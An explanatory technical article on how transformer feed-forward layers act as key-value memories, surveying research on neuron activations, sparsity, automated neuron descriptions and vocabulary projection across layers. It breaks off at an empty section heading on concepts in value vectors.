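# What Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Store, and How Activation Sparsity Varies with Depth

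## The feed-forward layer and the key-value reading of it

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, usually text, through a stack of similar blocks. Almost all large language models today are transformers. Each block consists mainly of an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. The feed-forward layers hold most of a standard transformer's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so they are a natural place to look for what a model has stored.

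One influential view treats each feed-forward layer as a key-value memory, in which a neuron (one hidden unit of the layer) detects a pattern in the input and adds a stored vector that shifts the model's prediction. Researchers have also observed that only some of a layer's neurons are active on any given piece of text, and that the share of active neurons changes from the first layer to the last. Whether the key-value view lets us read this change as a sign that deeper layers hold more abstract content depends a good deal on how the layers compute and what kind of model they are in.

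### Tokens, blocks and the residual stream

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (the English–German system had a vocabulary of about 37,000). It looks up a learned vector of d numbers for each token (d was 512 in the base model), adds a signal for the token's position, and sends the vectors through a series of blocks. The base model had six blocks for processing the input and six for generating the output. *Attention Is Not All You Need* (Gerber, 2025) notes that recent models can have more than a hundred.

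Each part of a block computes an update of the same length as the vector it receives and adds it to that vector. The running total for each token is called the residual stream. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes the parts of a model as reading from this stream and writing to it. After the last block, the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results are positive and sum to one. Models also rescale their vectors, a step called layer normalisation. Vaswani and colleagues apply it after each addition, so their stream is not strictly a sum. In Gerstner and Schütze's account, the layer reads a normalised copy, and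 the stream remains a sum.

In an attention layer, each position produces a query vector, and every position it can see supplies a key vector and a value vector. The layer compares the query with each key by a dot product (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results), turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and returns the weighted average of the values. Attention is the only part of the model where one token's vector can affect another's. The feed-forward layer applies the same function to each position independently, so it can use information from earlier tokens only if attention has already added it to the residual stream.

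Attention uses four d × d matrices, for queries, keys, values and output, which makes 4d² parameters. The classic feed-forward layer expands the vector to a width of 4d and then projects it back, so it needs two matrices of 4d² parameters each, or 8d² in all. At d = 512, attention has 1,048,576 parameters and the feed-forward layer has 2,097,152. The feed-forward layer therefore holds two-thirds of the parameters in a block with one attention layer. Each decoder block in the 2017 translation model has a second attention layer, which lowers the feed-forward share to half. These shares exclude the token vectors at the input and output. For larger recent models, *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) puts the feed-forward layers at over two-thirds of the parameters and over 80% of the arithmetic.

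### The layer as a sum over neurons

Without its bias terms, which are constants that play no part in the argument, a classic feed-forward layer computes

FF(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

Here x is the token's vector, K and V are matrices with one row per neuron, and f is a simple function that acts on each number separately. In the original design f is ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Call row i of K the neuron's key, kᵢ, and row i of V its value, vᵢ. Writing out the matrix product for a layer of m neurons gives

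FF(x) = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + … + f(x·kₘ)vₘ

Each neuron compares the input with its key to produce a score, f turns that score into an activation, and the neuron adds its value, multiplied by the activation, to the layer's output. This notation follows *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), which calls the activation a memory coefficient.

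Suppose a layer has four neurons with keys (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, −1), and its input is (1, 2). The dot products are 1, 2, −1 and −1, which ReLU turns into activations of 1, 2, 0 and 0. Only the first two neurons are active, so the other two add nothing for this token, whatever their values are. If the first two values are (2, 0) and (0, 1), the output is 1 × (2, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (2, 2), and the residual stream moves from (1, 2) to (3, 4). The input (−1, 0) would instead activate only the third neuron.

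This algebra holds for every network of this shape, including one with random weights, so being able to write a feed-forward layer as keys and values is no evidence that the layer stores anything a person would recognise. The function f gives a reason to take single neurons as the units. Without f, the layer would collapse to xKᵀV, and one could mix the keys with any invertible matrix, undo the mixing in the values, and get the same output from a different set of pairs. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) makes the same point about linear layers in general, that there is no unique way to write one as a memory. ReLU acts on each score separately, which rules out nearly all such mixing.

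### Where the idea of a memory comes from

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, built a network that answers questions about very short stories, such as where a character left an apple. The network turns each sentence of the story into two vectors, one for matching and one for output. It compares the question's vector with all the matching vectors, passes the scores through a softmax, and adds up the output vectors under the resulting weights. With keys for the matching vectors and values for the output vectors, the memory computes

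MN(x) = softmax(xKᵀ)V

This is the feed-forward formula with softmax in place of f. Softmax weights must sum to one, but feed-forward activations need not. In the toy layer the ReLU activations sum to three, whereas a softmax would give the four neurons weights of about 0.25, 0.68, 0.03 and 0.03. In a softmax memory, a better match for one entry therefore takes weight from all the others, though no weight ever reaches zero. Each ReLU neuron switches on or off regardless of the others, so the layer can write a large output or none.

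Geva and colleagues call this the only difference, which is correct for the two formulas. But the word "memory" tends to obscure another difference, in where the contents come from. The 2015 network fills its memory from the story it is processing, so the contents change with each story. The keys and values of a feed-forward layer are weights, which are fixed by training and stay the same for every text afterwards.

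The comparison dates back to an early version of the original transformer paper by Vaswani and colleagues, which has an appendix describing the feed-forward layer as attention over parameters. Irie and colleagues credit this appendix as the source of the idea. Vaswani and colleagues also replaced each feed-forward layer with attention over learned keys and values, keeping the parameter count the same. Two variants of this model scored 25.5 and 25.9 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, compared with 25.8 for the ordinary model.

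Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, replaced the separate feed-forward layer with learned key-value pairs, called persistent vectors, which they added to those that attention already searches. On enwik8, a test of predicting Wikipedia text character by character, their large model reached 0.98 bits per character with 114 million parameters, matching an earlier model with 209 million. Without the persistent vectors, the model performed poorly. Replacing ReLU with softmax in an otherwise ordinary transformer also did worse than the full redesign, so the two functions are not interchangeable. These results show that a key-value memory can do a feed-forward layer's job, but not what the feed-forward layers of an ordinary transformer do, an objection that Geva and colleagues raise themselves.

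Their own contribution was to make the analogy testable. They conjectured that each key captures one or more patterns in the text so far, and that the matching value represents the distribution of tokens that follow. For example, a key might respond to text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and its value might favour "while" as the next token. The second half of the conjecture makes sense because a value has the same length as the residual stream, so one can multiply it by the model's output matrix and see which tokens' scores it raises. They tested both halves on a 16-layer language model from 2019. The key-value reading is still applied to newer models. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the Llama and Gemma families, and Cetin and colleagues describe it as a common way to think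 about feed-forward layers.

### Smooth activation functions and gating

GELU and SiLU, two smooth functions similar to ReLU, have largely replaced it in newer language models. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) defines both. GELU(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. SiLU(z), which many papers call Swish, is zσ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). ReLU multiplies z by 1 when z is positive and by 0 when it is negative, whereas GELU and SiLU multiply it by a factor that varies smoothly with z and stays strictly between 0 and 1.

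That is why only ReLU, of the three, gives exact zeros over a whole range of inputs. Since Φ(z) is positive for every z, the product zΦ(z) is negative for every negative z and merely approaches zero as z falls, as *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) shows in detail. SiLU behaves the same way. Apart from rounding in the hardware, either function returns zero only when its input is exactly zero. The toy layer makes the contrast concrete:

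| Neuron | Score x·k | ReLU | GELU | SiLU | Softmax weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 0.68 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.27 | 0.03 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.27 | 0.03 |

With GELU or SiLU, all four neurons have nonzero activations, so calling the last two inactive requires choosing a cutoff.

The other change is gating. A gated feed-forward layer has a third matrix, G, and computes

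FF(x) = (f(xGᵀ) ⊙ xKᵀ)V

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Neuron i now has the activation f(x·gᵢ) × (x·kᵢ), the product of two comparisons. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several versions, among them SwiGLU (with SiLU as f), GEGLU (with GELU) and ReGLU (with ReLU). To keep the comparison fair he cut the number of neurons by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048 at d = 768, so that three matrices cost the same 8d² as two. After full pre-training, the error on held-out text (log-perplexity, where lower is better) was 1.677 for the plain ReLU layer, 1.636 for SwiGLU, 1.633 for GEGLU and 1.645 for ReGLU. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". Six years later *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood.

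The gains were small, but the design was widely adopted. The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families use SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), and Gemma uses GEGLU. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) state in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* that modern language models of this type consequently have no strictly zero activations. ReGLU would have them, because it multiplies a neuron by zero when its gate score is negative.

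A gated layer still computes a sum over neurons, with one value per neuron, but each neuron now has two vectors that it compares with the input. Authors disagree about which one to call the key. Ye and colleagues choose the one inside the SiLU, which Gerstner and Schütze call the gate. Activations can also be strongly negative. Suppose the third toy neuron, with key (−1, 0), gets a gate vector of (0, 1), and f is still ReLU. For the input (1, 2), the gate gives 2, the key gives −1, and the activation is −2. The neuron's activation would be 0 in the plain layer, but here it subtracts twice its value. "Detects a pattern, then adds a vector" is therefore a fair summary of a ReLU neuron but only a rough one of a neuron in a current model.

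### What each kind of model sees and predicts

The feed-forward formula is the same in every type of transformer. The types differ in which positions attention can reach and in what the model predicts. Both differences affect which inputs reach a neuron's key and what purpose its value could serve.

In an encoder, every token can attend to the whole text. BERT, released in 2018, is the best-known example. It learns by predicting tokens hidden during training. The original used GELU, while *MosaicBERT* (2023) describes a later version with a gated feed-forward layer. Decoder-only models, such as the GPT and Llama families, let each token attend only to itself and the tokens before it, and predict the next token at every position. Most current large language models are decoder-only.

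An encoder-decoder model has two stacks, an encoder that reads the full input and a decoder that then produces the output one token at a time, with access to the whole input and its own output so far. The 2017 translation model worked this way, and so does T5, which Shazeer used in his tests. T5 is trained on passages with several stretches removed. The encoder receives the remaining text, and the decoder produces the missing stretches.

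Geva and colleagues made their conjecture about models that predict the next token, where "the tokens likely to follow" has an obvious meaning. In BERT, the nearest equivalent would be the masked token at the same position. T5's encoder has no equivalent because it doesn't predict tokens. Its output goes to the decoder's attention layers, so a value vector in the encoder can influence word choice only through the decoder.

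## What makes a neuron fire

If each key captures a pattern in the text, the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly should have something in common. Geva and colleagues tested this in the 16-layer model from 2019, which has 247 million parameters and was trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million tokens. The model has 65,536 neurons, 4,096 in each layer. The researchers picked ten per layer at random.

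### The strongest inputs to 160 neurons

For each of these 160 neurons, they ran every sentence of the training set through the model and recorded the activation at every position. The sentence "I love dogs" gives three activations, for the prefixes "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". They showed the 25 prefixes with the highest activations to an expert, a graduate student in language processing, who looked for patterns that at least three of the prefixes shared. The expert called a pattern shallow if it was a recurring word or phrase, and semantic if it was a recurring topic. Only one expert reviewed each neuron, so it is unknown how often two experts would have agreed.

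The experts found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes, or roughly 16 to 20 of each neuron's 25, fitted at least one pattern. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1–9 and semantic ones in layers 10–16. For example, a neuron in layer 1 responds to prefixes that end in "substitutes". One in layer 6 combines the two types, responding to military texts that end in "base" or "bases". The top prefixes of a neuron in layer 16 come from passages about television shows and have no ending in common. The distinction between shallow and semantic is not always clear. A neuron in layer 13 responds to prefixes that break off inside a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7". The expert labelled this pattern semantic, but one could equally call it shallow.

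Geva and colleagues print all 25 prefixes for only one neuron, which is in layer 5. Of these prefixes, 21 end in the word "press". Some are about pressing a button in a video game, some about journalists and one about a wrestling move. The expert also recorded a semantic pattern, news and the press, based on four prefixes, three of which end in "press". Three other prefixes fitted no pattern. This neuron clearly responds to the word "press", and the semantic label adds little. Counting patterns per neuron can therefore make a neuron's behavior seem more varied than it is.

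In a second experiment, which needed no human judgement, the researchers took the top 50 prefixes for each of 1,600 neurons, 100 per layer. They deleted the first token, the last token or a random one from each prefix and measured how much the activation changed. Deleting the last token changed the activation more than deleting the first, but it had less effect in the upper layers. This fits the annotations, because a neuron that detects a final word should lose most of its activation when that word is deleted. The result is weaker evidence about what neurons in the upper layers respond to, because a neuron that is little affected by losing the last word may be responding to the topic, an earlier word or the position in the text.

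Haider, Farooq and colleagues (2024), in *Looking into Black Box Code Language Models*, applied the method to two models that write code, each with 32 layers and 327,680 neurons. They report the same order, with keywords in the early layers and broader concepts later. In a Python model, a neuron in layer 1 responds to the word "frame", while one in layer 14 responds to mathematical functions and to a comment containing an equation. But they chose neurons by searching the top 50 inputs for terms of interest, such as the name of a software library, which favours neurons with a recognisable theme. Even so, they found neurons in layers 18, 29 and 30 whose top inputs had no common theme. In the other model, a neuron as early as layer 8 responds to different ways of reporting an error. They concede that the boundary between the two regions is not very clear.

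### Neurons that detect tokens

A neuron's top inputs can show that it responds to "press", but not whether it responds every time the word appears or responds to nothing else. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) set a standard that covers both. They studied OPT, a family of decoder-only models released in 2022, in sizes from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron is either active or exactly zero. They recorded which neurons were active on each of over 5 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, mathematics, forum posts and code.

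To count as a token detector, a neuron must have at least 95% of its activations on five or fewer tokens. The researchers then discard any of these tokens that activate the neuron less than 95% of the time they occur. The remaining tokens must still account for at least 95% of the neuron's activations. Suppose a neuron is active 1,000 times, 970 of them on "school" or "schools". If at least 95% of the occurrences of each word activate it, it qualifies. If only half the occurrences of "schools" do, that token is discarded, and "school" alone would have to account for 950 activations. A neuron that qualifies is nearly always active on its tokens, whatever comes before them, and rarely active on others.

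The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 token detectors in the first half of the network, the only part examined. They are a small minority, since a single layer has more than 35,000 neurons. The same layers also contain many dead neurons, which never activated in the test data. Most token detectors respond to variants of one word. One in layer 1 activates on "title", "Title" and "titles", and one in layer 10 on "he", "him" and "himself", with and without capitals. Many detectors also write a vector that lowers the score of the token they detect.

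Successive layers mostly cover different tokens. Each layer of the 66-billion-parameter model has detectors for at most about 1,500 tokens, but the layers together have them for over 10,000, and most of the tokens detected in one layer have no detector in any earlier layer. Voita and colleagues found the same pattern for pairs and triples of tokens. They compare the layers to an ensemble, in which the parts work side by side, rather than to a sequence in which each stage builds on the last. A detector in a later layer is therefore not necessarily more abstract. A neuron that detects "school" in layer 10 does the same kind of work as one that detects "title" in layer 1, and the model needs both because it has many words to cover.

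Larger OPT models have more such neurons, but the 350-million-parameter model has no dead neurons and lacks the usual concentration of neurons on a few tokens. Unlike the other OPT models, it applies layer normalisation after the attention and feed-forward layers instead of before them. Voita and colleagues suggest that this explains the difference, but the models also differ in size, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

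### Neurons that follow position

Some OPT neurons depend on where a token stands in the text and hardly at all on what the text says. To find them, Voita and colleagues ran texts of 2,048 tokens through each model and computed, for every neuron, the mutual information between being active and position. This quantity measures how much the position tells us about whether the neuron is active:

I = (1/T) Σₚ [ fₚ log(fₚ/f) + (1 − fₚ) log((1 − fₚ)/(1 − f)) ]

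Here T is the number of positions, fₚ is the share of texts in which the neuron is active at position p, and f is its firing rate over all positions. If fₚ is the same at every position, both logarithms are zero and so is I. A neuron that is always active in the first half of the text and never in the second has f = 0.5, so its score is log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. Voita and colleagues call a neuron positional if it scores above 0.05. This threshold is fairly low, since a neuron that is active 70% of the time in the first half and 30% in the second scores about 0.08, even though its activation clearly still depends on the text.

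In the strongest cases, however, whether a neuron fires depends only on position, not on the text. Some neurons switch on and off at the same positions for Wikipedia, mathematics and code. In the second layer of the 125-million-parameter model, ten of these oscillating neurons have similar patterns, each slightly shifted, so that together they cover all positions without redundancy. Other neurons are active only before or only after a certain position. Models with 6.7 billion parameters or more have no oscillating neurons and rely on broader position ranges.

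Voita and colleagues argue that these neurons do not fit the key-value memory view. A strong positional neuron's activation depends on position regardless of the text, and its value does not seem to represent a meaningful distribution over tokens. Both halves of the conjecture by Geva and colleagues therefore fail for these neurons. The key-value formula still applies, since a positional neuron compares its input with a key and adds a value. The objection refutes the universal claim that every neuron is a rule from text to next token. It does not refute that claim for the token detectors, and Voita and colleagues say they confirmed it for some neurons.

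To test whether positional neurons depend on the absolute-position signal that OPT adds to each token's vector, Voita and colleagues trained two small models, one with the signal and one without. Both developed strong positional neurons, but only the model with the signal developed oscillating ones, and these appeared only late in training. A decoder can therefore learn to track position without the signal, though probably less exactly.

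### Sounds, voices and pitch

Geva and colleagues expected their account to hold for any transformer. Speech models offer a way to see what neurons respond to when the input is not text. In *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied MelHuBERT, which was trained on 960 hours of recorded English without transcripts. They started from a known property of the sound and looked for the neurons associated with it, whereas Geva and colleagues started from a neuron and looked for what its top inputs had in common.

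Lin and colleagues needed a definition of "active" that also works for activation functions such as GELU, which almost never output exactly zero. They counted a neuron as active on a short slice of audio if its absolute activation was in the top 1% of its layer. A neuron belongs to a phone (a single speech sound, such as the vowel "ah") if it is active on more than 1% of that phone's slices, which is more often than chance. They then divided the phones into groups, such as vowels, voiced consonants and unvoiced consonants, or phones spoken by women and by men. A neuron is specific to a group if it belongs to at least 80% of that group's phones and does not meet this threshold for any other group. The property neurons for gender, for example, are all the neurons specific to either women or men.

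Lin and colleagues found such neurons for phone class, for the speaker's gender and for pitch, with some overlap, especially between gender and pitch. To check that the neurons matter, they set the values of those specific to men to zero in a version of the model trained further to identify speakers. The error rate rose by 22.43 percentage points for male speakers and 2.24 for female speakers. Zeroing the neurons specific to women raised it by 18.58 points for female speakers and 4.1 for male speakers. Annotating top examples does not provide comparable evidence, because finding a pattern they share does not show that the model uses it.

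A property close to the raw signal, such as pitch, can fade in the middle of a model and return at the end. Activation patterns separated gender and pitch best in the first two layers and again in the last, and the middle layers had far fewer neurons for these two properties. The patterns separated phone classes in every layer, and best in layer 8. The early layers had many more property neurons than the last layer. Lin and colleagues suggest that early layers need more neurons because the information there is harder to access.

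### How top examples can mislead

Geva and colleagues kept the 25 prefixes that activated each neuron most strongly, out of more than 100 million. At least a tenth of a layer's neurons are active on a typical prefix, so the average neuron must be active on millions of prefixes in the training set. Nearly all of these activations are weaker than those on the examples the experts saw.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows how misleading a few top examples can be. The researchers fed BERT sentences from four sources and collected the ten that produced the highest value for each unit. For unit 221, the top sentences from a question website asked about the meaning of songs, those from one set of Wikipedia passages described events and began with a date, and those from novels had characters taking documents, cards or radios out of bags and pockets.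 Anyone who had looked at only one source would have been confident in a wrong account of the unit. Across the four sources, the researchers found an average of 2.5 different patterns per unit.

They also included two controls that the experiment on 160 neurons lacks: random directions in the same space and randomly drawn sentences. Two annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing which were top examples and which were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single units, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of those with random sentences. Single units thus looked no more meaningful than arbitrary mixtures of units. In another 38% of the sets of random sentences, only one annotator saw a pattern, so a single annotator would have reported a pattern in about a third of all such sets.

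These findings may apply only partly to feed-forward neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied the 768 entries of BERT's final output vector, which do not pass through an activation function of their own as feed-forward neurons do. ReLU gives a reason to expect single neurons to be more meaningful than random directions, but Geva and colleagues did not test that. Their annotators found a pattern for every neuron, far above a third, so chance alone cannot explain the result. Chance could still explain some of the weaker patterns, since three matches are easier to find by chance among 25 prefixes than among ten. The choice of text is less of a concern here because their model was trained only on Wikipedia, but it is a serious concern for a model trained on most of the web.

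Later work also examines weaker activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small share of its causal effect, and that the inputs behind lower activations are often very different. They evaluated their descriptions on images, so the exact share may differ for text, but there is a similar case in a language model. In the 12-billion-parameter model of the open *Pythia* family, one neuron in layer 10 reacts strongly to "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and even the misspelling "exmaple". *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) found these phrases by searching for prompts that maximise the neuron's activation, and reported that phrases about examples dominate only at activations above 5.

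*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) proposes interpreting different ranges of a unit's activation separately, because each concept tends to produce its own bell-shaped spread of activations in the same unit. A moderate activation may therefore indicate a different concept from a high one. The units in that paper, as in the BERT study, are entries of the vectors that pass between layers. Several patterns may produce even a neuron's highest activations. *NeuronScope* (2026) sorts the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly into groups and describes each group separately. Neurons that respond to several unrelated patterns would be expected under superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons.

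### Automated descriptions and their scores

Human annotators can examine 160 neurons, but hundreds of thousands are too many, so OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of the largest GPT-2 model. GPT-4 first writes a description from the excerpts that activate the neuron most, then uses only that description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other excerpts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, with 1 being perfect. Most descriptions scored poorly, and the average was about 0.15, but over 1,000 reached 0.8. OpenAI thought that neurons in later layers might be harder to describe. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) treats this work as the starting point for later methods.

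A high score did not guarantee an accurate description. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the descriptions of 300 of the neurons with scores of at least 0.8. They wrote sentences containing words that fit the description, and the neuron was active on 64% of them. They also collected text that activated the neuron, and the description fitted 50% of it. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". The test is strict because it counts any positive activation, however small, but these descriptions came from the top 0.6% by GPT-4's own score. Huang and colleagues also swapped activations between inputs and found no evidence that the described concepts affected the model's predictions through these neurons.

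The score can miss overly broad descriptions because of how it samples text. It used ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. For example, a neuron might be active only on "2000" but be described as "the years 2000 and 2001", which is wrong about one of the two years. If 1 excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that one of the five random excerpts reveals the error. If none does, the description can still get a perfect score.

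Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, improved the method and applied it to a newer model with gated layers, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They described all 458,752 of its neurons, 14,336 in each of 32 layers, at about five cents per neuron. Activations in a gated layer can be strongly positive or negative, so each neuron has two descriptions, one for each sign. One neuron's activations are most positive on mentions of the east, such as "east coast", and most negative on places in the Pacific Northwest. For each description, a language model wrote 25 candidates, and a second model, which the researchers had trained to predict activations, picked the best.

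On 100 random neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55. With a general-purpose model as the predictor, the scores fell to 0.38 and 0.34, so the absolute scores depend heavily on the predictor. The average score by layer falls from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rises again, so neurons do not become steadily harder to describe with depth. In layers 14–18 and 30–31 the scores form two clusters, which suggests that these layers mix neurons that are easy to describe with neurons that are hard to describe. The scores do not directly measure abstraction, since a neuron that detects a spelling can score as well as one that detects a topic. For example, the best description of one neuron in layer 31, near the output, was "word fragments" such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", and it scored 0.86.

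These scores are still based on 20 top excerpts and five random ones per neuron, and Choi and colleagues warn that the descriptions may not hold at lower activations. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) measured how much this matters. Their method starts from the weights instead of from examples. It looks for directions close to a neuron's weight vector that line up with a small set of related tokens in the model's vocabulary, and describes each direction separately. A gated neuron has two input vectors. In their account, the one inside the activation function controls whether the neuron fires and the other sets the sign of its activation, so they combine directions from both.

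A language model compared the resulting descriptions with those of Choi and colleagues for 150 neurons from layers 12, 18 and 22 of the same Llama model, judging which description better explained a given activation. The weight-based descriptions did best on inputs ranked between 100th and 500th by activation for a neuron, where they won 63–69% of the comparisons. In a sample of 2 million tokens, these inputs are still near the top of the range, but descriptions based on the very top examples were already becoming less accurate.

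Avrahamy and colleagues also scored the separate directions by layer, in Llama and in Gemma-2-2B. In the activation test, a language model wrote some texts that fit a description and some that did not, and the description passed if the fitting texts activated the neuron significantly more. In the matching test, a judge saw one of the neuron's top 1,000 inputs and had to pick the right description from five, so chance accuracy was 0.20.

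| Model and layer | Share passing the activation test | Random baseline | Share of inputs matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

The scores are well above chance in all four layers and show no steady trend with depth. A further test supports the idea that one neuron can hold several separate patterns. Removing one direction from a neuron's input weights reduced its activation towards zero on the inputs that matched this direction and left it nearly unchanged on the others.

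Even a good description of a neuron depends on what its activity is compared with. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) looks for neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a model of program code, that respond to a "for" loop. Wilam generates prompts in which "for" opens a loop and prompts in which it appears in another role, such as in a comment. Taking the difference between a neuron's average activations on the two sets removes the word's own contribution. The top prefixes of the "press" neuron could not separate the word from its meaning in this way. Wilam then divides the difference by the neuron's usual spread of activations for the same type of token in the same part of a prompt. With a coarser standard of comparison, the method picks out different neurons.

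A neuron's measured response to a code feature also depends on the surrounding code. Wilam varied how often other features, such as nesting or neighbouring constructs, appeared in the prompts. In the median case, this changed the measured response across neurons 2.34 times as much as drawing a fresh set of prompts from the original mixture. A list of neurons that respond to loops is therefore specific to the code used to find them.

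## What a neuron writes and how the writes form a prediction

The inputs that activate a neuron provide evidence about only half of the conjecture by Geva and colleagues. The other half is that the neuron's value favours the tokens that tend to follow the key's pattern. Checking this requires first translating the value, a vector of about a thousand numbers, into words.

### Reading a value as a list of tokens

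The model's final score for a token t is the dot product of the residual stream with uₜ, that token's column in the output matrix. Vocabulary projection replaces the residual stream with a single value v, computes v·uₜ for every token, and ranks the tokens by the result. The value raises the scores of the top-ranked tokens most and lowers those of the bottom-ranked tokens most.

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, explain how the list relates to the prediction. When a neuron with activation m adds mv to a stream x, the score of token t changes from x·uₜ to x·uₜ + m(v·uₜ). After the softmax, the probability of t is proportional to

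exp(x·uₜ) × exp(m(v·uₜ))

The neuron therefore multiplies each token's weight by a token-specific factor. The exponent of this factor is the product of v·uₜ, which is fixed by the model's parameters, and the activation m, which depends on the text. As long as m is positive, a larger activation strengthens the effect without reordering the list of tokens, so researchers can read the list without running text through the model.

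In the toy layer from earlier, the first neuron has an activation of 1 and a value of (2, 0). Suppose the vocabulary is "coffee", "juice" and "tea", with output vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.8). The projection gives 2, 0 and 1.6, so the neuron raises "coffee" most. Before the write, the stream (1, 2) gives "coffee" a score of 1 and "juice" a score of 2, which makes "juice" about 2.7 times as likely as "coffee". After the write, the scores are 3 and 2, which makes "coffee" about 2.7 times as likely as "juice".

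This calculation treats the value as if it went straight to the output matrix. For the last layer this is nearly true, because only a final normalisation comes in between. A value from an early layer also stays in the stream, but it can change what every later layer writes. Early layers might also represent information in a different form, which later layers convert. In their first study, Geva and colleagues call it naive to assume that all layers share one space, and the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) still lists this assumption as the method's main limitation.

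The assumption holds better in some models than in others. Gemma-2-2B uses the same vectors for tokens at the input and the output, so Avrahamy and colleagues consider projection valid even in layer 4. In Llama-3.1-8B, they use it only in layers 18 and 22, where the residual stream aligns best with the output matrix.

### How often a value matches its key

For each neuron in a 16-layer model from 2019, Geva and colleagues took the prefix that activated the key most strongly and checked whether the token that came next in the text was at the top of the value's list. In layers 1–10 the two tokens almost never matched. From layer 11 the match rate rose quickly, to a maximum of 3.5%. A random guess from the vocabulary of about 268,000 tokens would match 0.0004% of the time.

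A rate of 3.5% is thousands of times higher than chance, but it means that only about 140 of a layer's 4,096 neurons agree. The chance level of one in 268,000 is also easy to beat, because it assumes that all tokens are equally common. A value whose top token is "the" would match every prefix that continues with "the", and far more than one in 268,000 prefixes do.

In another respect the test is strict, because it uses only one prefix per neuron and only the top token. The researchers therefore took the 100 values that put the most probability on a single token, 97 of which were in layers 11–16, and compared them with the top 50 prefixes of their keys. The best published examples fit the conjecture well. The top token of one value in layer 15 is "part", which follows 92% of its key's top prefixes, such as "owing in large". The top token of another, in layer 16, is "line", which follows 84%.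 But "jail", the top token of a value in layer 12, follows only two of the 50 prefixes (4%), and for 54 of the 100 values the top token follows none. These 100 were the most promising of 65,536 values, so the conjecture in its original form describes only a small minority of neurons.

The near-zero rate in layers 1–10 has two possible explanations. Early values may favour particular next tokens but in a different space, as Geva and colleagues suggest, so that projecting them through the output matrix does not reveal those tokens. Or they may supply information for later layers to use rather than favour next tokens, in which case the conjecture is wrong for these layers.

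More recent measurements on GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019, suggest that the first explanation accounts for some of the gap. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) read a next-token prediction from the residual stream after each layer, once with the output matrix alone and once with a learned correction for that layer. After the first layer, the plain reading was right for 3.0% of tokens and the corrected reading for 9.0%. After the seventh, the figures were 10.8% and 19.0%, and after the last, both were 39.0%. The plain reading therefore misses some information in the early layers. But even the corrected reading finds only a small part of the final prediction in those layers, so the second explanation may also apply. These figures are for the whole stream, and individual values could behave differently.

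### Concepts in the value vectors

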